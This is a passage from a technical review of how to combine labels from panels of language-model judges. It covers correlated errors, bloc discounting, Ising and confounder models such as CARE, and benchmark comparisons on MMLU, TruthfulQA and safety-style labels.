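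Using shared errors as the signal is circular if the bloc is a majority, although they seem the most natural signal because they are what the evaluator wants to discount. A majority bloc's answers become the consensus, so its members appear to make no errors and keep their full votes. If two independent judges both correctly reject the bloc's answer, the method counts this as a shared error and may discount them instead. This signal failed throughout when Berti-Equille added a bloc that always gave the same wrong answer. The other two signals aren't circular because they never use the consensus.

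### When agreement comes from accuracy

Judges may agree because they are right. With two labels, two independent judges, each with accuracy a, have an expected agreement score of (2a − 1)². This exceeds 0.5 when a is above about 85%, so with a threshold of 0.5 the method would treat any two judges more accurate than that as copies.

Counting similar judges as fewer votes can greatly reduce accuracy if the other judges are worse. For example, a panel might have five independent judges, three with 95% accuracy and two with 70%. The three accurate judges have agreement scores of 0.81 with one another and 0.36 with the other two, so each of the three gets a third of a vote while the weaker two keep full votes. Majority voting by this panel is 98.4% accurate, but the weighted vote in BP-TD's first pass is 90.7% accurate because the two weaker judges decide the label whenever they agree.

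Low prevalence makes this worse. The two judges described earlier, which each flag a random 2% of responses, would have an agreement score of 0.92. An agreement threshold that works for exam questions could therefore put a whole safety panel in one bloc.

Raising the threshold can solve this problem, but raising it too far lets a large bloc dominate again. At 0.7, the most accurate of Berti-Equille's agents on MMLU left its group and regained a full vote. At 0.9, only nearly identical agents remained grouped, and the large Llama bloc again outvoted the rest. Otsu's method, borrowed from image processing, sets a threshold without labels by splitting the pairwise agreement scores into high and low. It gave 0.61 on MMLU, but it makes a split even if no judges are dependent, so the split isn't evidence that there is a bloc to discount.

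In Berti-Equille's simulation with 13 independent agents, unnecessary discounting lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.2% to 98.3%. Because those agents ranged from 30% to 92% accurate, many pairs would have had low agreement. A panel with several highly accurate judges and a few poor ones could lose much more accuracy.

Weighting judges by their known base model avoids confusing accuracy with dependence, because a judge's votes don't affect its weight. This can still reduce accuracy if the largest group is also the most accurate, as in the earlier panel with three copies of a 90% accurate model.

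### Dependence that crosses model families

Weights based on families don't correct for errors shared by judges from different families, and in Kohli's panel the most correlated pairs came from different families. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.34 between families. At that correlation, seven judges from seven different families would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes, but weights based on the base-model signal would still treat them as seven.

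Raw agreement can catch some of this dependence because it ignores brand names. It also doesn't have to divide the panel into separate groups. Suppose judge B agrees closely with A and C, but A and C don't agree closely with each other. B then gets a third of a vote, and A and C get half a vote each. A method that used separate groups would have to put all three judges in one group or separate B from one of the judges it resembles.

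BP-TD's weights are also softer than a rule that gives each group one vote, decided by its internal majority. If a group of six splits four to two, the internal-majority rule casts a full vote for the larger side. BP-TD casts four-sixths of a vote for one label and two-sixths for the other, so a divided group has less influence than a united one. With identical groups on MMLU, the soft weights were about 4 points more accurate. They don't help if the grouping is wrong, though, and the threshold is still all-or-nothing, so a pair of judges just below it counts as fully independent.

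Kohli tried weighting judges by inverting the matrix of their error correlations, so that the weights vary continuously with the strength of the dependence. This accounts for dependence between any two judges, even those from different families, but calculating the error correlations requires reference labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the link between each pair of judges from the votes, using the same model that infers the labels.

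## Methods that model links between judges or hidden causes of error

A language model judge may share training data with one judge, a prompt with another and a style of safety training with a third, but methods that divide judges into groups assume that each judge's dependence comes from one source. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that nested groups, such as those with a hidden teacher, therefore describe AI judges poorly, and they estimate a separate link for every pair of judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead look for hidden influences that make many judges err together, such as a preference for long answers.

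### A bias for each judge and a coupling for each pair

Balasubramanian and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Here, votes take the place of atoms. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j flags a response and 0 if it passes it, and let y be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The probability of a full set of votes is

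P(J | y) = exp[Σⱼ hⱼ(y)Jⱼ + Σ_{j<k} Wⱼₖ(y)JⱼJₖ] / Z(y).

The bias term hⱼ(y) sets how readily judge j flags responses with true label y when no other judge flags them. The coupling Wⱼₖ(y) contributes only when judges j and k both flag a response. Z(y) sums the exponential over all 2^K possible sets of votes from K judges, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If the other votes are held fixed, the log-odds that judge j flags the response are

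hⱼ(y) + Σₖ Wⱼₖ(y)Jₖ.

A flag from judge k multiplies the odds of a flag from judge j by e^W, where W is the coupling between the two judges. A coupling of 0.5 raises those odds by 65%, and a negative coupling lowers them. If every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent and the model is the same as Dawid-Skene.

Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to ten judges on three tasks. The table gives the average couplings.

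| Task | Anthropic pairs | Meta pairs | DeepSeek pair | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Relevance | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Summarization | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

On toxicity, a flag from one judge raised the odds of a flag from a judge in another family by about 34%. Between the two DeepSeek models, the increase was 77%. Couplings were usually higher within families, but on relevance the difference was small, and on summarization the DeepSeek pair was slightly below the cross-family average. These figures depend on labels that the model inferred from the same votes. If all ten judges make the same mistake, the model may infer the wrong label, and the couplings will then understate the shared error.

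### Why shared couplings still give a weighted vote

As with Dawid-Skene, Bayes' rule adds log[P(J | 1)/P(J | 0)] to the prior log-odds of harm:

log-odds of harm = log(π/(1 − π)) + log(Z(0)/Z(1)) + Σⱼ [hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)]Jⱼ + Σ_{j<k} [Wⱼₖ(1) − Wⱼₖ(0)]JⱼJₖ.

If the couplings are the same for harmful and safe responses, every term in the last sum is zero, leaving a weighted vote in which judge j's flag adds hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0). The couplings still change the bias terms that fit a judge's error rates and, through Z, the threshold.

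Suppose three judges each have about 80% sensitivity and specificity, with a coupling of 1.5 between every pair. The correlation between two judges' misses is then about 0.38, close to the average error correlation that Kohli measured on MNLI. The bias terms are −0.75 for harmful responses and −2.25 for safe ones, so each flag has a weight of 1.5, compared with 2.8 under independence. If half of all responses are harmful and all three judges flag one, the Ising model gives a 90% probability of harm and the independence model gives 98.5%. At 5% prevalence, the probabilities fall to 33% and 78%, so the Ising model labels the response safe and the independence model labels it harmful.

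Class-specific couplings make the effect of one judge's vote depend on the other votes. Suppose two judges both react to alarming words in safe responses, which gives them a coupling of 2 among safe responses and 0 among harmful ones. When both flag a response, the pairwise term adds 0 − 2 = −2 to the log-odds of harm, on top of their separate weights. This divides the odds of harm by about 7.4. A weighted vote can't reproduce this because each judge's weight stays the same regardless of how the other judges vote.

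### Correct error rates and a wrong label

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which the independence model assigns high probability to the wrong label even with every judge's true error rates. Half of the items belong to class 1, which can represent harmful items. Judges 1 and 3 tend to flag the same items (coupling 4.46), and judge 2 tends not to flag items that either of them flags (couplings −2.75 with judge 1 and −4.82 with judge 3). The couplings are the same in both classes, so the best rule is a weighted vote. The table compares the weights in that vote with those of the independence model.

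| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 28.0% | 38.3% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | 8.5% | 97.2% | 2.0% |
| Weight under independence | −3.3 | 3.1 | −4.9 |
| Weight in the true model | −0.3 | −2.1 | −6.3 |

Suppose the votes are (0, 1, 1), meaning that judge 1 passes the item and judges 2 and 3 flag it. Under the true model, this combination has a probability of 0.000193 in class 1 and 0.00483 in class 0. The probability of class 1 is therefore

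0.000193/(0.000193 + 0.00483) = 0.038.

The independence model multiplies the separate error rates instead:

- class 1: 0.720 × 0.383 × 0.255 = 0.0702
- class 0: 0.085 × 0.0277 × 0.980 = 0.0023

This gives class 1 a probability of 0.968.

The main reason is that judge 2's weight changes sign. Judge 2 looks better than chance on its own, but it mostly flags items that judges 1 and 3 pass, and those two pass class 1 items more often than class 0 items. Once their votes are known, a flag from judge 2 is evidence for class 0.

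The example is extreme. Judges 1 and 3 are wrong on 82% and 86% of items, so majority voting is only 16% accurate, and the votes (0, 1, 1) occur on 0.25% of items. Across all eight vote combinations, the independence model with the true error rates is 83.8% accurate and the best rule is 86.2% accurate. An evaluator couldn't learn the model behind the example from three judges' votes, because they supply seven free frequencies and the model has ten unknowns. The example proves that correct error rates are not enough for a correct label, but it isn't evidence that real panels often fail this way.

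### A fixed error rate however many judges vote

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not help the independence model, even if every judge is better than chance. In their theorem, the judges' votes depend weakly on one another for safe responses, and a minority of judges flag each safe response. For harmful responses, the dependence is so strong that nearly all the judges vote the same way. They usually flag the response, but they pass a fixed share of harmful responses.

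The theorem codes a flag as x = 1 and a pass as x = −1, and makes the probability of the votes proportional to

exp[(β/2K)(Σⱼ xⱼ)² + hΣⱼ xⱼ].

Here β is the strength of the dependence and h pushes all judges towards flagging or passing. For safe responses, β is below 1 and h is negative. For harmful ones, β is above 1 and h = c/K, where c is positive. This push shrinks as the panel grows and never becomes strong enough to prevent near-unanimous mistakes. As K increases, the share of harmful responses that nearly all judges pass approaches

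1 − p = 1/(1 + e^(2cm)),

where m is the positive solution of m = tanh(βm).

With one set of values that Balasubramanian and colleagues simulated (β = 2 and c = 1.5 for harmful items, β = 0.5 and h = −0.5 for safe ones), the formulas give these results for a very large panel:

- On safe items, about 16% of judges flag.
- On 94.6% of harmful items, about 98% of judges flag.
- On the other 5.4% of harmful items, about 2% of judges flag.

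Each judge has a sensitivity of about 93% and a specificity of about 84%. The independence model labels an item harmful if enough judges flag it, so it always misses the 5.4% of harmful items that almost no judges flag. Harmful items make up 70% of the simulated data, so the model's error rate approaches 0.7 × 5.4%, or 3.7%. The best rule labels an item harmful if nearly all or almost none of the judges flag it, and safe if about 16% do. Its error rate approaches zero.

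That rule works only because the theorem assumes that safe items rarely receive a near-unanimous pass. In most safety evaluations, judges probably pass most safe responses unanimously. If they also all pass a harmful response, its votes look the same as those of an ordinary safe one, and no rule based on votes can separate the two. The theorem shows that the independence model can lose accuracy when the dependence between judges carries information about the label, but even a perfect model of that dependence would leave many shared misses uncorrected.

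### Fitting the couplings

A version of EM fits the model by estimating bias terms and couplings instead of confusion matrices. The difficult part is computing Z, a sum that has 1,024 terms for ten judges but more than four billion for 32.

Balasubramanian and colleagues avoid computing Z by replacing the probability of the full set of votes with a pseudo-likelihood, the product of the probabilities of each judge's vote given all the others. Estimating the parameters then means fitting a logistic regression for each judge in each class, with the other judges' votes as predictors and the current label probabilities as weights.

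This shortcut has trouble with exact copies. If two judges always agree, each one's vote perfectly predicts the other's, and their estimated coupling grows without limit unless a penalty limits it. If an evaluator also uses the pseudo-likelihood to estimate the labels, the copied model's votes have no effect on the estimate, because each copy's vote is certain given the other's under both labels. A penalty reduces this loss, and an evaluator with ten or fewer judges could avoid it by calculating Z exactly.

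The couplings also need much more data than Dawid-Skene's error rates. The table counts the unknowns for two labels.

| Judges | Dawid-Skene | Ising, shared couplings | Ising, class-specific couplings | Free vote frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 31 |
| 10 | 21 | 66 | 111 | 1,023 |

With ten judges, 55 of the class-specific model's unknowns describe votes on harmful responses, so low prevalence is an even bigger problem than for Dawid-Skene. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend starting with the independence model and adding couplings only if the judges remain correlated after accounting for the uncertain labels. They also suggest checking whether different random starts give similar results and whether the predicted probabilities are accurate on a small labelled set.

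### Replacing many couplings with a few hidden causes

One hidden factor can link every pair of judges. Suppose a factor z, such as response length, raises judge j's log-odds of flagging a response by λⱼz. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, if the effect is weak, the coupling between judges j and k is approximately λⱼλₖ. Ten values of λ then describe the dependence among ten judges, instead of 45 pairwise couplings. A strong effect also creates links among three or more judges at once, which pairwise couplings can't represent.

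CARE (Confounder-Aware Aggregation for Reliable Evaluation) estimates hidden factors of this kind. Zhao and colleagues assume that a judge's score depends on a true quality Q and on one or more confounders C, which are hidden influences other than quality. For safety labels, Q would be harmfulness. With a single confounder, a simple version is

Xⱼ = aⱼQ + bⱼC + noise,

where Xⱼ is judge j's score and the loadings aⱼ and bⱼ measure how strongly that judge responds to quality and to the confounder.

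### The sparse-plus-low-rank split

CARE starts from the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If scores are normally distributed, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known. Hidden factors leave few zeros, because they affect many judges at once. To separate their effect from direct links between judges, Zhao and colleagues write

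Θ = S − L, with S = K_JJ and L = K_JH K_HH⁻¹ K_HJ.

The K terms are blocks of a precision matrix that includes both the judges (J) and the hidden factors (H). S contains the links between judges that remain when the hidden factors are held fixed. CARE assumes that S is sparse, meaning that few pairs of judges have a direct link, such as one caused by nearly identical base models. L contains the links that the hidden factors create, and it has low rank because there are only a few factors.

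Since only Θ can be estimated directly, CARE looks for the S and L that minimize

½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖*).

The squared term measures how badly the split fits the data. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in S, and penalizing it pushes weak direct links to zero. ‖L‖* is the sum of L's singular values, and penalizing it keeps the number of hidden factors small. The settings γ and τ control the strength of these penalties.

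CARE-SVD, a version for numerical scores, treats the eigenvectors of L as the hidden factors. Each eigenvector gives a set of weights for the judges, and the method computes the final score with the weights from the factor identified as quality.

But L alone doesn't determine the factors, because mixing quality and length into two new factors can leave L unchanged. Zhao and colleagues prove that the factors are unique, apart from their order and sign, if they have different strengths and their loadings are orthogonal, which for one confounder means Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ = 0. If no loading is negative, orthogonality requires that no judge respond to both quality and length, a condition few real judges are likely to meet.

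According to another of their results, small departures from orthogonality cause small errors, but large ones can make the influences on judges' scores impossible to separate. If every judge responds to quality and length in the same proportions, the two influences produce a single factor. Its weights can't remove the preference for length because no judge's scores differ from the others' in a way that would reveal it.

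The number of items needed also depends on how much the factors differ in strength. The error bound for CARE-SVD is proportional to 1/(δ√n), where n is the number of items and δ is the smallest gap between the factors' eigenvalues. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed for the same bound.

### Three groups of judges and a tensor

CARE-Tensor, the version for yes-or-no labels, uses votes from three judges at a time to resolve the ambiguity that pairs leave. With one yes-or-no confounder, such as whether the response is long, each response is in one of four hidden states: harmful and long, harmful and short, safe and long, or safe and short. CARE-Tensor uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between groups, though judges within a group may still be linked.

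If the groups are independent once the hidden state is known, the average product of their scores is

T = E[X₁ ⊗ X₂ ⊗ X₃] = Σ_{q,c} π_qc μ_qc⁽¹⁾ ⊗ μ_qc⁽²⁾ ⊗ μ_qc⁽³⁾.

Here X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the groups' lists of scores, π_qc is the share of items in state (q, c), and μ_qc⁽¹⁾ is the first group's list of average scores in that state. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, producing a three-dimensional table, or tensor. With votes of 0 and 1, each entry of T is the share of responses that three particular judges, one from each group, all flag.

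A tensor decomposition finds the four states whose products add up to this table. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each state for a response, and adding the two states with Q = 1 gives the probability of harm:

P(Q = 1 | X) = Σ_c P(Q = 1, C = c | X).

This extends the three-judge argument for Dawid-Skene from two hidden states to four and from single judges to groups of judges. With four states, and using only each judge's average score, the panel needs at least ten judges to meet Kruskal's condition, which guarantees a unique solution. Zhao and colleagues used between 11 and 20 language models as judges.

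The guarantee also assumes that the grouping is right. In a simulation with 12 judges and 10,000 items, choosing groups from the estimated links reduced the error in the recovered averages by more than a factor of ten compared with random groups.

Low prevalence is a further difficulty. CARE-Tensor's guarantee requires a number of items proportional to 1/π_min², where π_min is the share of items in the rarest state. If each state contains a quarter of the items, π_min is 0.25. If 1% of responses are harmful and half of those are long, π_min is 0.005, and the requirement is 2,500 times as large. The requirement is an upper bound, so CARE-Tensor may need far less data in practice.

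### Choosing the factor that represents quality

Neither decomposition identifies which factor is quality. By default, CARE-SVD treats the leading eigenvector of L as the quality factor, assuming that quality causes the strongest shared variation among judges.

The choice of factor can matter more than the rest of the method. Suppose six judges respond only to quality, with loadings of 0.7, and four respond only to length, with loadings of 1. Quality, length and each judge's noise all have a variance of 1. This panel satisfies the orthogonality condition, so enough data would separate the factors perfectly. The eigenvalue is higher for length (4/5 = 0.80) than for quality (2.94/3.94 = 0.75), so the default rule selects length. The final score is then uncorrelated with true quality. A plain average of all ten judges would have a correlation of 0.64 with true quality, and the correct factor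 would reach 0.86.

CARE-Tensor can make the same mistake when it decides which states have Q = 1. It multiplies each state's average scores by the leading eigenvector of L and assigns Q = 1 to the two highest totals. If harm raises this total by 1 and length raises it by 2, the totals are:

- safe and short: 0
- harmful and short: 1
- safe and long: 2
- harmful and long: 3

The two long states rank highest, so CARE-Tensor would label long responses harmful and short ones safe.

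Zhao and colleagues simulated a strong confounder using 36 scores per item. Of these, 24 depended only on the confounder, 9 only on quality and 3 on both. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but in this test it used a small labelled set to match the states to quality and was given the correct groups in advance. The simulation therefore supports the decomposition but not the label-free rule for identifying quality.

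The default rule did work on real ratings. On six datasets covering tasks such as text simplification and restaurant reviews, the leading factor gave the lowest error of any factor CARE-SVD recovered, although two of the datasets had only one usable factor. Quality may well be the main influence on judges' scores in such tasks, but on safety labels the strongest shared influence could be a reaction to alarming words.

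Another experiment shows how hard it is to interpret the leading factor. Zhao and colleagues added two simple programs, one sensitive to length, and two human raters to a panel of ten language models. CARE-SVD put the length-sensitive program mainly on a separate factor, as intended. On the factor identified as quality, the human raters had loadings of 0.34, while Mistral-7B had 0.80 and four other language models also had higher loadings than the humans. The human ratings may have been noisier, but the factor may also partly represent what language models have in common.

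A more direct test uses a small anchor set of human-rated items. The evaluator chooses the factor that best agrees with the human ratings, which takes few labels because there are only a few factors to choose from. If the quality factor matches human labels 80% of the time and the length factor 50%, and their matches are independent, an evaluator with 30 labelled responses will choose the right factor about 99% of the time. But the sample must include harmful responses. If 1% of responses are harmful, a random sample of 30 contains no harmful ones 74% of the time.

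When no human ratings are available, Zhao and colleagues suggest preferring a factor that affects competent judges broadly and rejecting one that depends on a few judges. This rule could reject the four length-driven judges in the example above. It won't detect a bias that nearly all judges share, and an anchor set can't fix a factor that already mixes quality with such a bias.

### Identical judges and tuning

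CARE has trouble when two judges always give the same score. The covariance matrix then has two identical rows, so its inverse, the precision matrix, doesn't exist. A judge that passes every response, which can easily happen at low prevalence, causes the same failure because its score never varies.

Judges that are near-copies of each other make the inverse of the covariance matrix unstable. For two judges with a correlation of 0.99, the inverse's diagonal entries are about 50 times as large as for uncorrelated judges, and at 0.999 about 500 times. Small sampling errors can then change the split between S and L. An evaluator can merge exact copies before running CARE without losing information. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix also makes it invertible, but the result then depends on the constant.

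CARE-Tensor has about as many unknowns as the class-specific Ising model. For ten judges, it estimates 40 average scores, three free state probabilities and a covariance matrix with up to 55 separate entries, or up to 98 unknowns in total. CARE-SVD has fewer unknowns if there are few factors and direct links, but the number of factors and links it finds depends on the penalties.

Those penalties are hard to choose without reference labels. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset as a validation set, or 750 reference labels for a dataset of 5,000 items, and chose the settings that performed best on it. Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned their settings by hand "for best performance", which also normally requires reference labels. Both methods beat majority voting on toxicity data, but the published results don't show how well either would do if an evaluator had to choose every setting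 from the votes alone.

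## Comparisons on question answering and text classification

Researchers compare aggregation rules fairly by running them on questions with known answers and using those answers only for scoring. In these tests, Dawid-Skene sometimes beats majority voting and sometimes does much worse. The result depends largely on whether the judges that agree most with one another are also the most accurate.

### Nine judges of similar accuracy

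Kohli tried several ways of combining the votes of the nine judges, which together were about as informative as the votes of two independent judges. Dawid-Skene used only the votes. Two other rules also used reference labels to set the judges' weights, one based on each judge's accuracy and the other on the correlations between the judges' errors. Both used cross-validation so that an item's own label never affected its result. The table gives accuracy in percent.

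| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by accuracy (uses labels) | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weighted by error correlations (uses labels) | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge (uses labels) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

Dawid-Skene was 1.3 points worse than majority voting on MNLI, 0.8 points better on AlphaNLI and about equal on the other two. Kohli suggests that correlated errors distorted its estimates on MNLI. That is plausible, but the difference is only 13 items out of 1,000.

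Weighting by accuracy was a weak test on MNLI because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, which made their weights nearly equal. The five least accurate judges had a combined weight of 3.30, more than the 2.78 of the four most accurate. The four least accurate outweighed the three most accurate by 2.62 to 2.10. The weights could therefore break ties, which occurred on 11 items, but could never overturn the label with the most votes. Log-odds weights, which are best if the judges are independent, would have had the same limitation.

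Weights based on error correlations can change more labels, but they were unstable. They gained 1.4 points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI, which Kohli attributes to overfitting.

Removing a judge sometimes worked better than reweighting the whole panel. On MNLI, removing any one of the six judges raised the accuracy of majority voting. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was about as accurate as the average judge, but its errors were strongly correlated with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

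### Thirteen agents and a weak bloc

Berti-Equille tested a much less even panel of 13 agents built on five base models. Some were variants that used persona prompts or retrieved documents, or that voted over five sampled answers. The agents answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU, SciQ (school science), ARC-Challenge (school-level reasoning) and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are popular misconceptions.

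| Base model | Agents | Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Accuracy on TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43–49 | 52–58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 76–83 | 74–81 |
| Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 | 1 each | 61–63 | 44–56 |

These agents answered questions rather than grading other models' outputs. They also ran on small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters. The experiment therefore gives evidence about how aggregation rules respond to a bloc, but little about how often safety panels contain one.

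Berti-Equille randomly split each question set in half 40 times, tuned the methods that needed it on one half, and measured accuracy on the other. The table gives the averages in percent. BP-TD is the method that gives a group of similar agents about one vote in total.

| | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 160 | 100 | 160 |
| Majority voting | 62.4 | 96.9 | 65.0 | 84.7 |
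| Dawid-Skene | 50.0 | 96.9 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
| BP-TD without discounting | 51.3 | 96.9 | 56.6 | 84.9 |
| BP-TD, known base models | 71.6 | 97.6 | 58.6 | 87.9 |
| BP-TD, agreement threshold 0.5 | 71.6 | 96.9 | 61.5 | 83.2 |
| BP-TD, threshold tuned with labels | 75.1 | 96.9 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| Correlation fusion | 74.3 | 96.2 | 64.5 | 87.0 |
| CARE, tuned with labels | 58.0 | 95.9 | 68.3 | 85.9 |

Dawid-Skene scored more than 12 points below majority voting on MMLU because it followed the six Llama agents. Its answers matched the most popular answer among those agents on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. The six agents often agreed with one another, so Dawid-Skene rated them as the most reliable. Across all 13 agents, the correlation between its reliability ranking and the true accuracy ranking was −0.62.

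More rounds of estimation made this worse. Without discounting, BP-TD's first pass is the same as majority voting, and its accuracy was 62.4%. After 18 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 51.3%, because each round gave the Llama bloc more credit.

Dependence between the agents caused this result, not a fault in the software. On simulated answers from 13 independent agents, the same Dawid-Skene code scored 99.2%, compared with 97.8% for majority voting.

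Discounting the blocs beat majority voting by about 9 points on MMLU without using any labels. When BP-TD used agreement to set the weights, its estimated ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ranking. Correlation fusion, a database method from 2014, did about as well as the tuned version of BP-TD, but its results varied more from split to split. Only the discounted versions of BP-TD beat majority voting by a statistically significant margin.

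The gain was smaller in a larger test of 10,000 MMLU questions. Majority voting scored 67.4%, BP-TD with known base models 70.7%, and the version with a tuned threshold 74.8%. Tuning the threshold requires labels, so an evaluator without them would gain about 3 points over majority voting, or some 320 correct answers. The agents' accuracies were closer together in this test, which left less to correct.

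Other methods designed to handle dependence between agents did poorly on MMLU. Two versions of Dong and colleagues' copy detection scored 53.0% and 57.0%. CARE's published code usually returned no solution because some agents gave identical answers, so Berti-Equille added a small constant to the correlation matrix. With that change, CARE scored highest of all the aggregators on TruthfulQA, but not significantly higher than majority voting. Berti-Equille converted each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, which may also have lowered CARE's scores.

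### When discounting a bloc helps

With the same 13 agents, BP-TD gained on MMLU and lost on TruthfulQA. The vote shares may explain the difference. Under majority voting, Llama has 46% of the votes, Qwen has 31%, and the three agents that each have a different base model have 23% together. Giving each base model one vote reduces Llama and Qwen to 20% each and raises the other three to a combined 60%.

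On MMLU, the single agents were much more accurate than Llama, so the average accuracy of a vote rose from 59.5% to 62.1%. On TruthfulQA, they were slightly less accurate than Llama, and the average fell from 60.0% to 56.1%. On both benchmarks, Qwen lost influence although it was the most accurate model.

Berti-Equille then varied the panel by taking 713 subsets of the agents on each benchmark, 2,852 in total. Of each 713, 378 were random and 335 were built so that the Qwen agents formed the largest group. With known base models, the results were:

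- When the largest group was not the most accurate, discounting beat majority voting in 98% of random panels on MMLU and 87% on ARC. The median gains were 10 and 4 points.
- When the largest group was the most accurate, discounting lost in 84% of random panels on MMLU and 77% on ARC. In the panels built around Qwen, it lost in 87% and 94%. The median losses on MMLU were 3 and 5 points.

On TruthfulQA, discounting did worse in most panels of either kind, and on SciQ it made little difference. The 2,852 panels reuse the same agents and questions, so they amount to far fewer than 2,852 independent tests. On MMLU in particular, the strong bloc was always Qwen.

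Two controlled experiments support the same explanation. Berti-Equille added up to ten noisy copies of the most accurate Qwen agent to the MMLU panel, each with 10% of its answers replaced by random wrong ones. The accuracy of majority voting rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, and BP-TD without discounting reached 82.5%. BP-TD with known base models stayed between 71% and 72%, because it counted the copies as part of one group.

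The other experiment added to the ARC panel a bloc of agents that always gave the same wrong answer. Majority voting collapsed once the bloc had a majority. BP-TD stayed at about 86% when it was given the information that the added agents shared a base model, and at about 72% when it had to identify the bloc from agreement alone. Discounting a bloc's votes therefore protects against agents that are usually wrong, but it also reduces the weight of useful votes when the bloc is usually right.

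### Telling the two cases apart without labels

An evaluator without labels would need a way to tell whether the largest bloc is strong or weak. Berti-Equille chose two candidate statistics before seeing the results. The first was how often the bloc's most popular answer matched the other agents' most popular answer, and the second was how often BP-TD changed the majority-vote answer.

Neither statistic reliably distinguished panels that discounting helped from panels that it hurt. Given one panel of each kind, a perfect statistic would always rank the pair correctly, and guessing would do so half the time. Across all four benchmarks together, the first statistic was right 53% of the time and the second 51%. On individual benchmarks, the first ranged from 53% to 67% and the second from 48% to 85%.

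The average level of agreement doesn't show when discounting will help either, since it was nearly the same on MMLU and TruthfulQA, where discounting had opposite effects. A better statistic may exist, but, as with the earlier panel of three copies, any test would have to assume which agents err independently.

### Using judges' answers to predict one another

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes that assumption for every judge. It proposes two rules that use how well one judge's answers predict another's, which an evaluator can measure without labels.

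Optimal Weight (OW) is a weighted vote. If there are K possible answers and a judge has accuracy x, its weight is

log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)].

The accuracies are unknown, so one version, OW-L, chooses the values that best reproduce the observed relationships between pairs of judges. If judge j gives a particular answer, judge i should give the same one with probability

xᵢxⱼ + (1 − xᵢ)(1 − xⱼ)/(K − 1).

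With two labels, this is the agreement equation behind the three-judge formula. Another version, OW-I, treats the output of the second rule as correct and counts how often each judge matches it.

That second rule is Inverse Surprising Popularity (ISP). For each possible answer, it compares the actual number of votes with the number predicted if the judges had answered differently. To make the prediction for judge i, ISP takes the probability that i would give the answer if another judge j had given a different answer from its actual one, and averages this probability over all the other judges. ISP then selects the answer whose vote count most exceeds its prediction.

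Suppose two judges are always right and two guess at random between two options. If the accurate judges choose the first option and the guessers choose the second, majority voting produces a tie. ISP predicts 1.67 votes for the first option and 2.33 for the second. The prediction for the first is lower because the accurate judges always agree, so neither would choose it if the other had chosen the second. Each option actually gets two votes, so ISP correctly selects the first, which got more votes than predicted.

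A bloc can mislead ISP in the same way that it can mislead Dawid-Skene. Consider the earlier panel of three 70% accurate copies and two independent 90% accurate judges. Even when both independent judges disagree with the copies, the copies' answer gets 1.09 more votes than predicted, and the other answer gets 1.09 fewer. ISP therefore always chooses the copies' answer and is 70% accurate.

Both rules assume conditional independence. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to questions that vary in difficulty, using a model like GLAD, but that model still can't represent a misconception that most judges share. The rules also shuffle the answer options so that each judge has a single accuracy. For safety labels, shuffling discards the difference between a judge's sensitivity and specificity, as the one-coin model does.

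Ai and colleagues tested panels of four language models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The models chose the better of two chatbot responses (UltraFeedback), answered MMLU questions, and predicted whether women in an Indian maternal health programme run by the non-profit ARMMAN would listen to their next message. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the stronger model from each family.

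| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | 73.1 | 90.1 | 85.5 |
| ISP | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| OW-L and OW-I | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Best single judge (uses labels) | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |

Choosing either the stronger or the weaker model from each family gives 16 possible panels. Dawid-Skene beat majority voting in 46 of the 48 comparisons, by 1.6 points on average. OW-L beat majority voting in 47 comparisons and ISP did so in 46. This is the best evidence that label-free weighting can help when no model family dominates the panel.

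But some of the gain comes from having an even number of judges. Majority voting breaks 2–2 ties at random, so any informative weights improve on it. On UltraFeedback, OW scored exactly 73.66% whether the panel contained the stronger or the weaker Llama model. That would happen if OW gave Llama's vote no influence and followed the majority of the other three judges. An evaluator who knew which judge to drop could do the same without estimating weights.

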